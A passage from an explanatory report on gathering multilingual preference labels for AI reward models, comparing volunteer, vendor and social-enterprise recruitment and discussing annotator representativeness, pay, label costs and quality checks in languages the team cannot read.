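| compar:IA | No personal characteristics | Probably students and people already interested in AI |
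| Basque comparison site | Education and level of Basque | Graduates with high or native proficiency |

All three favour people with internet access, spare time and confidence in writing the language. Someone who speaks Malagasy but can't read it could not have contributed to Aya without help. Some Aya volunteers had to leave meetings because of power cuts. People who use AI at work may also avoid sites that publish prompts, or at least not enter their work questions there, as Termignon and colleagues suspect happens on compar:IA.

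A reward model learns the preferences of whoever votes most. Suppose students cast 80% of the votes on a site and prefer a long explanation to a short answer 70% of the time, while everyone else prefers it only 30% of the time. The long explanation wins 62% of the votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would score the long explanation about 0.49 higher than the short answer, for students and non-students alike. If students had cast half of the votes, the votes would have split evenly and the scores would have been equal.

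A team that knows who voted can correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented people. The Basque researchers recorded enough to do so for education and proficiency. compar:IA can't, because it collects no personal characteristics, to protect privacy and make joining easy. Its team is considering asking users optional questions about themselves, which seems a reasonable compromise. Without accounts, it is also hard to tell whether a hundred votes came from a hundred people or from one person.

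Weighting can't help if a group is missing altogether. Singh and colleagues warn that French examples might contain a lot about France and little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. One person supplied all of Aya's Sindhi examples. If the same happened with preference labels, a judge would learn that person's taste, and nobody could tell how far other speakers shared it. A programme can limit each person's influence by capping how many of their labels go into training. For the smallest languages, though, a cap may leave too little data, and the only remedy is to recruit more people.

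Visitors to comparison sites also behave differently from ordinary chatbot users. They may type short questions to test the models, or vote without reading both answers. Termignon and colleagues add that a site promoted as a service for French may attract unusually many questions about French culture. Those questions are useful for testing local knowledge, but a reward model also needs training data from everyday requests.

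### The case for volunteers

Volunteers can bring in languages that organisers hadn't planned for. Aya's original list of 101 languages did not include Wolof, which is spoken mainly in Senegal, but speakers contributed so much that the team added it to the dataset. Contributors also challenged the organisers' decisions about what counted as a language or a dialect.

Volunteers also often know what is missing. The Telugu ambassador made sure that Aya included many Sathakams, a form of poetry that children learn at school and that chatbots barely understood. The Malagasy ambassador planned to use the data for speech-to-text apps to help people who can't read.

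Language communities, however, vary in how easily they can organise such an effort. Cohere For AI cites 2,430 research papers per million speakers for Basque and only 1.5 for Hausa, although Hausa has 70 million speakers and Basque about half a million. A Basque university could build its own comparison site and call on a community that already cared about language technology, whereas a Hausa programme may have to build that support first.

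### The objection to unpaid work

Critics of unpaid data work can point out that companies benefit from labour they would otherwise have to pay for. Cohere paid for some of the work connected with Aya, hiring professional annotators to correct translated prompts for a test set at 30 Canadian dollars an hour, its standard rate for highly complex tasks. If the volunteers spent five minutes on each of the 204,114 examples, they gave about 17,000 hours, worth about 510,000 Canadian dollars at that rate.

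Organisers could not send thank-you gifts to volunteers in Somalia and Yemen because carriers would not deliver them, and shipping a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars.

One reply is that contributors had other reasons to take part. Singh and colleagues say contributors were motivated by community, identity and social justice, and several ambassadors are among the paper's co-authors. This is the organisers' own account, though. People who needed the money may never have joined, so unpaid work also affects the data by leaving out their views.

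Another reply is that everyone can use the results. Cohere released the Aya dataset under a licence that permits commercial use, so a start-up in Dakar has the same right to use it as Cohere. But a company with more computing power can do more with the data, and access doesn't guarantee that a language will benefit. *Aya Model* reports that Cohere had to leave Wolof out when it trained the model, despite the volunteers' work. The Icelandic volunteers helped improve a model owned by OpenAI. They may have considered better Icelandic in a widely used product a fair return, but they had no control over what OpenAI did with the model afterwards.

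The Basque prize draw showed that some people will click without reading when rewards depend on volume. This is a much stronger reason to check the work and pay by the hour than to pay nothing.

Whether contributors should be paid also depends on how much work they do. Someone who votes three times on compar:IA spends a few minutes and gets free use of the models, while editing thousands of examples to a company's guidelines is a job, even for someone who enjoys it. A programme could reasonably leave casual votes unpaid, offer wages to anyone it relies on for regular work, and tell both groups beforehand who will own the labels and which models the labels will train.

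## Recruiting paid native speakers through vendors and social enterprises

A programme that needs thousands of comparisons in specific languages by a deadline usually pays for them. AI developers rarely employ enough speakers of languages such as Gujarati or Polish, so they hire an intermediary. Some use a commercial vendor, such as the translation company Translated or the data-labelling company Scale AI. Others work with a social enterprise such as Karya, which also aims to bring better-paid work to poor communities. The intermediary finds and manages the annotators, and the developer may never speak to them.

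### From applicant to annotator

An intermediary can invite people who have worked for it before, advertise, or ask local organisations to publicise the work. It then checks that applicants know the language and, if the programme requires it, that they come from the right region. Those who pass try a few realistic tasks and learn the guidelines before they start labelling.

Wang and colleagues report that annotators for HelpSteer, the English dataset that began the series, took a training course and completed preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested *MENLO*'s annotators first. A programme should pay everyone who takes such a trial, including those who fail. Otherwise applicants bear most of the cost of a strict test, and those who can't afford an hour's unpaid work will drop out first.

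Some annotators need an introduction to the technology as well as the task. For *Samiksha*, Karya's training explained how chatbots differ from search tools and what mistakes they commonly make. Bhat and colleagues report that language experts translated the material, and that each language team had a coordinator who answered questions and gave workers individual feedback. A coordinator is especially useful when nobody at the developer reads the language, because workers can ask the coordinator whether a word is wrong or merely old-fashioned.

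Deciding which annotators to remove is hard, because one who often disagrees with the others may be careless or may be the only one from a particular region. Before the programme drops anyone, someone who reads the language should look at the disputed items, and the annotator should have a chance to explain.

### Fluent speakers in 13 languages

Scale AI supplied the annotators for the English parts of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (general, science and coding), and the company Translated supplied those for the other 13 languages. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and coding annotators needed experience as software engineers. For the multilingual part, Wang and colleagues required "Language Fluency", which a non-native speaker could also meet, such as a Dutch person who learned German at school.

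More than 6,400 people worked on the dataset, and the paper breaks down where they lived. Its 77 countries and regions include Britain and Greece twice each, under different codes, and a few codes belong to no country. Even so, the breakdown gives a rough idea of how many annotators lived where people speak the language:

| Language | Share of multilingual items | Share of multilingual annotators living in the main places where people speak it |
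|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30.2% | 21.4% (mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong) |
| Korean | 10.4% | 7.1% (South Korea) |
| Japanese | 7.0% | 4.4% (Japan) |
| Russian | 6.0% | None in Russia |
| Italian | 5.2% | 5.0% (Italy) |
| Polish | 2.2% | 2.6% (Poland) |

One column counts items and the other counts people, so a small gap between them may only mean that some annotators did more work than others. The Russian row is more informative because the dataset has about 480 Russian items but the list of countries doesn't include Russia, so people living elsewhere apparently judged all of them. Around one in ten of the multilingual annotators lived in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand, although none of the 13 languages is English.

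Someone who moved from Seoul to Toronto at 30 can still judge whether a Korean summary reads well, but may know less about recent slang, current prices or which office now issues a document. Someone who grew up in Toronto with Korean parents may speak the language every day but never have written a formal letter in it. Living abroad probably does little harm to labels for summaries and essays, but more to labels for local advice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* leaves out medical, legal and financial advice, which limits this harm.

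Some evidence suggests that distance affects judgement. Hamna and colleagues cite a 2024 study of image generators by Melissa Hall and colleagues, in which annotators from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotyped pictures of it as representative. However, emigrants know far more about their home country than most outsiders do, so the effect may be much weaker for them.

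The breakdown also shows that a single language name can cover several varieties. Of the multilingual annotators, 7.6% lived in Spanish-speaking Latin America and 3.4% in Spain, but the paper counts all the items as Spanish. Of the annotators in mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, about 40% lived in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the team didn't separate Simplified from Traditional Chinese when it chose the prompts. "Software" is *ruanjian* in Beijing and *ruanti* in Taipei, so an annotator from one city could mark down an answer that reads naturally in the other. A developer can avoid this by asking the vendor to match annotators to items by language variety.

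### Region-matched speakers in 47 varieties

Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta recruited paid native speakers for *MENLO* through third-party services and screened more than 1,000 people. Translators had to be native speakers from the region where their language variety is used, and annotators had to meet similar criteria. The team therefore used separate pools for Brazilian and European Portuguese, and for Mexican and European Spanish.

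The paper reports 1,934 annotators, but this total adds up the people who worked on each of the four quality dimensions, so anyone who worked on two is counted twice. The largest group for one dimension had 530 people, so the true number is between 530 and 1,934, or about 11 to 41 per variety.

The team also trained one or two expert annotators per language, who gave the others feedback and rated some answers themselves. When the researchers tested AI judges on *MENLO*, they treated the experts' ratings as correct wherever they were available. Experts can settle disputes for a team that can't read Thai or Gujarati, but this gives one or two people a lot of influence. If the only expert for Kenyan Swahili comes from Mombasa and considers Nairobi usage sloppy, other annotators may learn to mark it down. Their agreement would then rise, making the labels look better than they are. Having two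 experts from different regions record where they disagree would make this easier to notice.

Meta used only ten language varieties when it later asked people to rate the answers of a model trained with a *MENLO* judge, partly to be sure of finding qualified native speakers. A developer that expects to need human ratings after training should book annotators for both rounds at the start.

### Karya's workers in India

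Karya's workers do their tasks on a smartphone app. In an earlier project for Microsoft, more than 2,000 villagers recorded conversations to help build speech technology. In *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram describes *PARIKSHA* as the workers' first experience of evaluating AI answers and as a new business opportunity for Karya.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers on the research team and at Karya wrote 20 prompts per language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada prompt asked why film actors rise to political prominence in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. Three workers judged each item, for about 90,000 judgements in total. They chose between two answers or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. In a separate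 task, they rated single answers.

Karya's *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* reports that the work took under three weeks. At about five minutes each, 90,000 judgements would take roughly 7,500 hours. Spread over three weeks and ten languages, that is 36 hours a day per language, so a fairly small pool of 18 people per language, each working two hours a day, could have done it.

The small number of prompts also saved time. In Hindi, the team made 4,180 comparisons from 20 prompts, or about 209 per prompt. That is sensible for ranking 20 models, but it gives a reward model very few different requests to learn from. The team also cut answers to 300 words to make them easier to read on phone screens, so the labels are of little use for training a judge on longer answers.

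Three organisations shared the work on *Samiksha*. Karya recruited the workers and ran the tasks. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works to involve the public in AI governance, designed the community's role, and Microsoft Research India advised on methods and analysed the results. Together they collected about 150,000 human assessments in 11 languages.

The 14 civil society organisations that helped set the topics worked closely with the communities concerned. Seven already ran chatbots, so they could describe questions people had asked. The organisations received no payment for their time, which may have favoured those with staff to spare. The interviews were mainly in English, though some people switched to Hindi, Marathi or Malayalam.

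After the evaluation, Bhat and colleagues held workshops with 11 experts from six organisations. One organisation, from Nagaland in north-east India, objected to career advice that steered young people towards digital and AI courses. It said many there want to move to a big city and train for beauty and spa work. None of *Samiksha*'s 11 languages is a Naga language, so the language teams alone might never have raised this objection.

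### Are Karya's workers typical Indians?

*PARIKSHA*, an earlier report on the same project by Watts, Gumma and colleagues, says that Karya's workers "represent the average Indian". Karya hires in every Indian state and focuses on rural and marginalised communities, so its pool probably includes people whom an ordinary vendor would miss. But the researchers collected no demographic information beyond native language, so nobody can check the claim from their data.

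*Samiksha*'s healthcare pilot, which Hamna and colleagues ran in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, has the clearest description of the workers. The 15 workers were aged 19 to 36, and all used chatbots regularly. Eleven were women, and 14 had an undergraduate or graduate education. This small group may not resemble the workers in the larger studies, but it was clearly younger and better educated than India as a whole. The pilot doesn't contradict Karya's description of whom it hires, because a graduate can still be poor and live in a village.

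Comparing written answers excludes people who can't read, even though they could record conversations for a speech project. Workers who give spoken explanations don't have to type, but they still have to read the answers. A programme that wants the views of people with little schooling could have the app read both answers aloud, although the workers would then be judging the synthetic voice as well as the text.

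### Choosing between them

| | Translated, for *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Third-party services, for *MENLO* | Karya, for *PARIKSHA* and *Samiksha* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 13 widely used languages | 47 language varieties | 10 and 11 languages, all in India |
| Entry requirement | Fluency | Native speaker from the region | Native speaker |
| Human judgements | At least three for each of 8,063 items | About 81,000 | About 90,000 and 150,000 |
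| Source of the prompts | Old chat logs | Researchers' templates, adapted by native speakers | Native speakers |

No team has put the same items through all three arrangements, so we can't tell which gives the best labels. The only timing we have is Karya's three weeks, for the project with the fewest prompts.

Hiring a vendor is the easiest way to cover several large languages at once, but the developer gives up some control. Wang and colleagues could only guess whether Scale AI's training had led its annotators to give stronger judgements than Translated's annotators did. Meta kept more control by writing its own screening tests and building its own tool, which takes staff and time. Karya's partners gave workers and local organisations the most say over the content, but that network can't supply speakers of Polish or Yoruba.

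Developers can ask any of the three for each annotator's region, language variety and an anonymous identifier. Without the identifiers, nobody can later check whether one person supplied half of the Vietnamese labels.

### What "native speaker" means in practice

The cheapest way to find out whether people are native speakers is to ask them. Most will answer honestly, but someone who needs the work has a reason to exaggerate. A language test catches some of these people, but it can also reject native speakers. A woman who has spoken Tamil all her life but went to an English-medium school may struggle with a formal written passage, yet know at once that an answer sounds rude. A foreign student of Tamil might understand the passage but not notice the rudeness.

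The test should therefore resemble the job. Applicants could choose between two short answers that differ only in politeness or one idiom, then explain their choice aloud. Trusted speakers from more than one region should agree on the right answer beforehand. Otherwise, the test will only measure how closely an applicant's dialect matches the examiner's.

Where annotators live matters when people in different countries share a language. *MENLO*'s Bengali speakers are from Bangladesh, while *Samiksha*'s are in India. *Samiksha* counted the Bangladeshi payment services as a mistake, but they could be the right answer for *MENLO*'s annotators. If a developer merged both sets of labels as "Bengali", the reward model would be trained on contradictory labels without any information about the user's country.

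For some varieties, schooling is a better guide to an annotator's suitability than the language they speak at home. *MENLO* includes Modern Standard Arabic, which people learn at school and hardly anyone speaks at home. A suitable annotator would be someone who grew up with an Arabic dialect and studied in the standard language. *MENLO* also includes romanized Egyptian Arabic, the informal spelling people use in text messages, and a good school record is very little evidence that someone can judge it well.

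People may also name a larger language as their native one instead of the dialect they grew up speaking. Someone who grew up speaking Bhojpuri in Bihar may call themselves a native Hindi speaker, because Indian officials often count Bhojpuri as a form of Hindi. Even if their Hindi is excellent, they may hear some phrases differently from someone in Delhi.

A short questionnaire would cover most of this. It could ask which language people spoke at home as children, which language their school used, where they grew up, where they live now, and what they read and write in the target language each week. The programme should keep the answers with the labels, but record a region instead of a village, because in a small language community a person's age, village and school may be enough to identify them.

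### Working conditions, according to the programmes

Wang and colleagues report detailed assurances from both of their vendors. Translated says active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and are paid on time. It matches people with jobs, so they spend less unpaid time searching, and restricts new sign-ups to limit competition. The restriction helps existing annotators but could make it harder to add people from an underrepresented region. Contracts are in plain language and don't ask annotators to give up their right to take legal action. Annotators can speak to a human representative and appeal bad ratings or disciplinary decisions.

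Scale AI says that it sets pay by project, skill and local living costs, and shows the rates on its platform. It offers round-the-clock support and an anonymous hotline, and specialists review pay disputes. Neither vendor's account mentions a union or any other way for annotators to negotiate together.

Meta says only that third-party services paid *MENLO*'s translators and annotators "based on local regulations", which could mean no more than the legal minimum. Karya paid its *PARIKSHA* workers several times the Indian minimum wage, according to Watts and colleagues. All of these statements come from the companies or their research partners.

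### What workers say

Watts and colleagues asked three annotators in each language about their experience. Most had never worked with AI answers before, and all of them found the tasks interesting. They generally preferred comparing two answers to rating one in detail, because rating took longer and they had to check online for made-up facts. In Odia and Tamil, the answers contained so many grammatical errors that they were tiring to read. These comments are useful for planning the work, but annotators may hesitate to complain about pay or treatment to their employer's partner.

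In August 2023 Rebecca Tan and Regine Cabato of *The Washington Post* reported on Filipinos who worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, in *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in "digital sweatshops"*. Nearly all of the 36 current and former workers they interviewed said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. Scale AI replied that such delays were very rare and that it was continually improving its pay system. The report came out a year before work on *HelpSteer3-Preference* began and doesn't concern Translated, but it shows why a developer should ask annotators directly whether they have been paid, instead of relying on the vendor's description.

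Researchers have also criticised how little say data workers have. *Samiksha* cites a 2022 study of outsourced data work in Latin America, by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada, to argue that companies which recruit crowd workers set the terms, decide what counts as acceptable work and often leave little room for feedback. This is unfair to the workers, and it can also damage the labels. If a guideline rewards a style that sounds wrong in Thai, the annotators will be the first to notice, but they are unlikely to mention it if disagreeing could cost them their next job.

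Protecting workers from distressing material can leave gaps in the data. The *PARIKSHA* team decided not to show Karya's workers toxic text and had GPT-4 judge the safety of the Hindi answers instead. A list of banned words missed many toxic answers because it contained mostly the basic forms of each word. *HelpSteer3-Preference* likewise removed unsafe material before annotators saw it. A reward model trained on such data learns nothing from native speakers about insults or threats in their language. A programme that needs those labels should recruit a separate group who know what they will see, offer them counselling, and let them stop at any time without losing other work.

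## Working out the cost of a usable label

A programme that pays someone $2 to compare two answers has not bought a usable label for $2. It usually needs several people to judge each pair, pays others to recruit and supervise them, and discards some of the results. It also has to prepare the work in each language before anyone compares anything. This formula combines the costs:

cost per usable label = (annotators per pair × hours per annotation × hourly pay × (1 + overhead)) / share of pairs kept + fixed cost per language / usable pairs in that language

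Overhead means the costs that grow with the amount of work, such as supervision and the vendor's margin, expressed as a fraction of pay. The fixed cost is what the programme spends on a language regardless of how many pairs it collects, such as the cost of translating the guidelines and screening applicants.

As an illustration, suppose three annotators judge each pair, and each takes 12 minutes and earns $10 an hour. One annotation costs $2 in pay, so three cost $6, and a 50% overhead brings the total to $9. If the programme keeps 80% of its pairs, each usable label costs $11.25, because it also has to cover the discarded ones. Now suppose that setting up the language costs $4,000:

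| | 600 usable pairs | 100 usable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation, per label | $11.25 | $11.25 |
| Fixed cost, per label | $6.67 | $40.00 |
| Total per label | $17.92 | $51.25 |
| Total for the language | $10,750 | $5,125 |

### Why small languages cost more per label

The smaller set costs about half as much as the larger one but contains only a sixth as many labels. At 100 pairs, halving pay to $5 an hour would lower the cost per label by only 11%, and would probably drive away some of the few people who can do the work. Collecting another 100 usable pairs would cost $1,125 and lower the average cost per label to $31.25. That is possible only if the language has enough willing annotators or the existing ones have time for more.

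Real datasets vary in size by at least this much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has about 2,400 Chinese pairs and 170 Indonesian ones. If set-up had cost $4,000 per language, it would add less than $2 to the cost of each Chinese pair and about $24 to each Indonesian one. *MENLO* has about 137 pairs per language variety, so the same sum would add about $29 to each pair. Whitehouse and colleagues don't publish *MENLO*'s actual set-up costs.

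*IndicMT Eval* (2022), which had language experts judge machine translations into Indian languages, calls its approach expensive and laborious, and says its dependence on experts makes it hard to repeat in other low-resource languages. The experts earned a monthly salary, which is partly a fixed cost because the programme owes it even in a month when few items are ready to judge.

Some set-up work is optional. Hamna and colleagues decided not to write model answers to their health questions, partly because checking them would have taken so much expert time. The accounts also omit some costs, such as the civil society organisations' unpaid advice. A programme that used the same method but paid for this advice would have to add several hours per organisation to the fixed cost.

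### How the task affects the bill

The number of annotators in the formula is the number the programme pays, which may be higher than the number whose judgements it uses. Wang and colleagues collected up to five annotations per pair and kept three. Paying five people instead of three would raise the $11.25 in the example to $18.75.

The published minimum number of annotators can also understate the work. Whitehouse and colleagues required at least three per pair, but they collected 81,014 annotations for 6,423 pairs, an average of 12.6 per pair. If each annotation rates one of the two answers in a pair, about six people judged the average pair.

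Quality checks also add to the cost. In the *PARIKSHA* pilot, Watts and colleagues included every pair twice, with the answers swapped, to see whether the verdict stayed the same. Repeating every pair doubles the annotation work and cost, so in the next round they repeated only 10% of pairs, which adds 10%.

Showing annotators several answers at once can make each pair much cheaper. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono and colleagues obtained 4,099 pairs (79% of those possible) from 522 prompts. They don't report pay or time. If one person from each of their two annotator groups had spent 20 minutes on every prompt at $10 an hour, total pay would have been $3,480, or 85 cents per pair. The cost per prompt, $6.67, is a better guide to the value of the data because pairs from the same prompt overlap.

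*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Annotators ranked and rated nine models' answers to each question, and the team trained on one pair per question, the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. If rating nine answers took half an hour, each pair cost $9 in pay per annotator at the project's rate of $18 an hour. The team could build more pairs from the other ratings without paying anyone again.

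### Published pay and prices

Few projects that collect preference labels publish what they paid, so this section also covers similar work. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) hired people through an annotation company to judge model output. *xPQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about products, bought relevance labels through the vendor Centific. For *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022), three speakers of Gondi, a language of central India, scored the quality of collected sentences.

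Two studies from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* asked crowd workers whether two sentences had the same meaning, and *Don't Rule Out Monolingual Speakers* had them describe pictures and short animations in Hindi, Tamil or English.

| Source | Work | Pay or price |
|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues (*PARIKSHA*) | One judgement, about five minutes | Rs. 10 |
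| Hamna and colleagues (*Samiksha* pilot) | Writing or localizing a question | Rs. 10 |
| Hamna and colleagues (*Samiksha* pilot) | One evaluation task | Rs. 20 |
| *CARE* | Chinese and Arabic annotation | $18 an hour |
| *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* | Judging model output | $14 to $30 an hour, by place and experience |
| *xPQA* | One relevance label | $0.09 (Chinese) to $0.38 (Korean) |
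| *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* | One score | Rs. 5 |
| *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* | One judgement of a sentence pair | $0.05 |
| *Don't Rule Out Monolingual Speakers* | Describing images | $1.20 an hour in India, $12 in the US |

The formula needs both hourly pay and time, and most of these sources give only one. *CARE* doesn't report how long its annotators took, and the *Samiksha* pilot doesn't report how long it took to earn Rs. 20. *PARIKSHA* reports both. Its workers earned about Rs. 120 an hour, or $1.41 at Rs. 85 to the dollar, roughly the exchange rate in 2024 and 2025. Three judgements on one item cost Rs. 30 ($0.35), and pay for all of the roughly 91,000 judgements came to about $11,000.

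With the 50% overhead and 80% yield of the earlier example, a *PARIKSHA* comparison would cost about 66 cents per usable label instead of $11.25. A fixed cost of $4,000 spread over 600 pairs would be ten times the annotation cost. Set-up would probably cost less in India too, but programmes that pay low wages still gain the most from spreading that cost over more pairs.

Watts and colleagues describe Karya's pay as several times the Indian minimum wage, but *Don't Rule Out Monolingual Speakers* put Delhi's minimum at $1 an hour in 2021. At that rate, *PARIKSHA* paid less than one and a half times the minimum. Minimum wages differ between Indian states, so their description may be accurate where the workers lived. Karya's account of its evaluation work for Microsoft gives no wage.

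*xPQA* has the clearest comparison between languages because one vendor priced the same task in 13 of them. A relevance label cost $0.13 in Hindi, $0.18 in English, $0.22 in Arabic and Spanish, $0.30 in German and $0.32 in Japanese. English was cheaper than ten of the other twelve languages, so a budget based on English prices would have been too low for most of them. The list contains no small languages, so it can't show whether annotators charge more when speakers are scarce. These are prices to the customer and presumably include the vendor's margin, so adding that margin to the formula as overhead would count it twice.

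The task affected the cost more than the language did. In German, having someone search for an answer cost $2.00, nearly seven times as much as a relevance label. A quote for simple labels is therefore a poor guide to the price of comparing two long answers and checking their facts.

### Programmes that publish only a standard

Several programmes describe a pay policy without giving an amount. Translated promises at least the local minimum wage, *MENLO* refers to local regulations, and *IndicMT Eval* says its salaries followed government norms. These policies can't go into the formula, and a minimum wage is only a lower limit on what annotators earned.

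Publishing more detail about annotator pay is practical. *DRISHTIKON* (2025), a test of how well models understand Indian culture, lists the average hourly pay for each language or state. A developer that uses a vendor should ask for both the vendor's price and the amount annotators will receive, since the price alone doesn't reveal their pay.

The English preference labels for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, cost about $8 million by an outside estimate. Meta reported collecting more than a million comparisons, so each would have cost less than $8. Because the estimate is dated and didn't come from Meta, it is a poor guide to the price of a Tamil or Polish label today.

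### What volunteers save

Using volunteers removes pay from the formula but not the other costs. Someone still has to run the website, answer questions and check the work. Overhead calculated as a percentage of pay would be zero, so a volunteer programme should enter it as a dollar amount, which was $3 per pair in the worked example. Without pay, and with everything else unchanged, a label would cost $10.42 instead of $17.92 at 600 pairs, a saving of 42%. At 100 pairs it would cost $43.75 instead of $51.25, a saving of only 15%.

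Using volunteers saves even less money if the programme has to discard more of their work. In the Gondi project, volunteers provided most of the translations, but the researchers paid three speakers to score samples of the collected data. Aya paid for gifts and shipping, and a public comparison site such as compar:IA pays for the computing behind every answer its visitors request, including those they never vote on.

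### What model-made labels cost

Providers charge for models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *MENLO*'s prompts average 76 tokens and its answers 692, so a model judging a pair of answers reads about 1,460 tokens, plus its instructions. Suppose it reads 2,500 tokens and writes 1,000 per judgment, and judges each pair twice, once in each order. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the label costs 7.5 cents. The label in the human example costs $11.25, which is 150 times as much, and it would still cost 15 times as much if the model's price were ten times as high.

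The gap is much narrower at *PARIKSHA*'s rates, where three human judgements cost about five times as much as the model's label. The same text also takes more tokens in some scripts, which raises the model's price in those languages.

The price of a usable model label also includes the cost of having native speakers check whether the labels are any good. They need to label about 680 pairs to measure their rate of agreement with the model to within three percentage points. At $11.25 per pair, plus $4,000 to set up the language, the check costs $11,650. If the model labels 10,000 pairs for $750, the total is $12,400, or $1.24 per label, and the check accounts for 94% of it. This is still far cheaper than paying people to label all 10,000 pairs, provided the model's labels pass. If they fail, the programme has paid for the check and has only the 680 human labels as training data.

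A model may also seem to waste fewer pairs because it declares fewer ties. In *PARIKSHA*, when people found made-up facts in both answers, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for human annotators. Those extra verdicts would count as usable in the formula, although many of them may teach a judge to prefer one falsehood to another. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a team should measure this again for the model it uses.

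Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, even though they had the strongest models. This suggests that human labels were worth their price for some tasks, though not necessarily for comparisons in Hindi or Indonesian.

Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms of use can limit the commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4. A company should check its provider's terms before ordering labels, to avoid paying for labels it isn't allowed to train on.

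## Checking quality when nobody on the team reads the language

A team that collects labels in ten languages can usually read only a few of them. In the others, managers can see which response each annotator chose but can't tell whether the choice was sensible. Hiring professionals doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI says that professional human translators produced MMMLU, its multilingual version of a widely used English knowledge test. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements, found that the Hindi part contained ungrammatical sentences and read like archaic machine translation. Hindi speakers on the study's team then compared three versions of 50 items without knowing which was which. A fresh translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro won 45% of the votes and a version that Gemini had edited won 38%, which left at most 17% for the published text.

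### Entry tests and gold items

The first check comes before anyone starts work. A trusted speaker writes gold items, each a pair in which one answer is clearly better, and applicants choose between the answers. The table shows how likely people of different ability are to pass a 20-item test with a pass mark of 16, and one twice as long with a pass mark of 32:

| How often the applicant is right | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 32 of 40 |
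|---|---|---|
| 50% (flips a coin) | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 24% | 11% |
| 85% | 83% | 86% |
| 95% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

The short test keeps out nearly everyone who guesses, but it admits about a quarter of weak applicants and rejects 17% of the people who are right 85% of the time. Doubling its length mainly helps keep out weak applicants.

A programme can also hide gold items among ordinary work to catch people who stop reading after they are hired. If it dismissed everyone who scored below 16 out of 20 each month, only 57% of annotators with 85% accuracy would remain after three months. It is better to look at which items a low scorer missed than to dismiss them automatically.

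Gold items work best for obvious faults, because questions of tone often have no single right answer. A team with enough annotators can choose items on which nearly all of them agree. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 15 people to label the themes in English excerpts from community conversations. They then used excerpts on which 13 or 14 had agreed as hidden checks in their main experiment, where annotators failed 11.6% of the checks. That is about the failure rate to expect from people as careful as the original 15, because one or two of them had also given the "wrong" answer on each excerpt.

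### What a manager can check without reading

Some signs of careless work are visible in any language. Two *MENLO* answers together contain about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words in English, so nobody can have read both in 20 seconds. If the software puts the answers in random order and an annotator picks the first one in 70 of 100 pairs, a result that lopsided would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Software can also find duplicate explanations and answers in the wrong script.

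Changes in length can also help identify bad edits, but only on average. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of annotators wrote feedback on model answers and another edited the answers to match. Some editors ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed. These bad edits shortened English answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. But individual edits varied by 700 to 800 characters in both groups, so a change in length isn't enough to show that a particular edit is bad.

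These checks catch people who rush. Someone who reads slowly and carefully but knows the language badly will pass all of them.

### Peer review in Aya

Aya relied on its volunteers to check one another's work. In three linked tasks, they wrote text in their language, edited what other speakers had written, and rated one another's edits. Any attentive speaker can spot a misspelling or an answer that ignores the question, so this review can catch many errors without an expert.

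However, Singh and colleagues did not remove examples for getting poor reviews. They released everything contributors had written from scratch. They kept an edit only if it changed at least five characters, and left out languages with fewer than 50 contributions. The reviews may have encouraged people to do better work, but anyone who trains on the data still has to filter it.

The points system could also distort the reviews, because reviewers earned extra points for editing and so had a reason to change text that was already good. Longer examples tended to receive more approval, though the correlation was weak (0.27), with length accounting for about 7% of the variation in approval. Singh and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer longer, complete answers. But the project's guidelines had asked for fuller answers, so reviewers may only have been following instructions.

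Peer review also requires enough qualified reviewers. Aya had only one Zulu contributor, so nobody else could review that person's work. English had 130 contributors, but it was a second language for 95 of them, so a reviewer could easily miss an unnatural phrase that the writer had also missed.

A programme can adapt this method to preference labels by having a second speaker judge some of the pairs. The second speaker should not see the first label, because people tend to accept a plausible suggestion.

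### Coordinators and expert validators

A language coordinator like *Samiksha*'s can correct a misunderstanding before it affects many labels. Bhat and colleagues report that the project's language experts checked workers' questions for any that were hard to understand, lacked relevant details or contained personal information. They also checked that each worker's questions differed from one another.

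That last check would also be useful for labels. A coordinator can learn very little from one click on "both bad", but 60 in a row suggest that the annotator has given up or misunderstood the option.

The experts validated the questions, not the workers' preferences between answers. Preferences are harder to validate, because an expert can show that a question is off topic, but an expert who disagrees with a preference may just have different taste. If experts overrule every label they dislike, the labels will reflect the opinions of one or two people, even though the programme paid many. The programme should probably let experts correct clear mistakes, such as a misread prompt, and record other disagreements without changing the label.

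### Estimating each annotator's reliability

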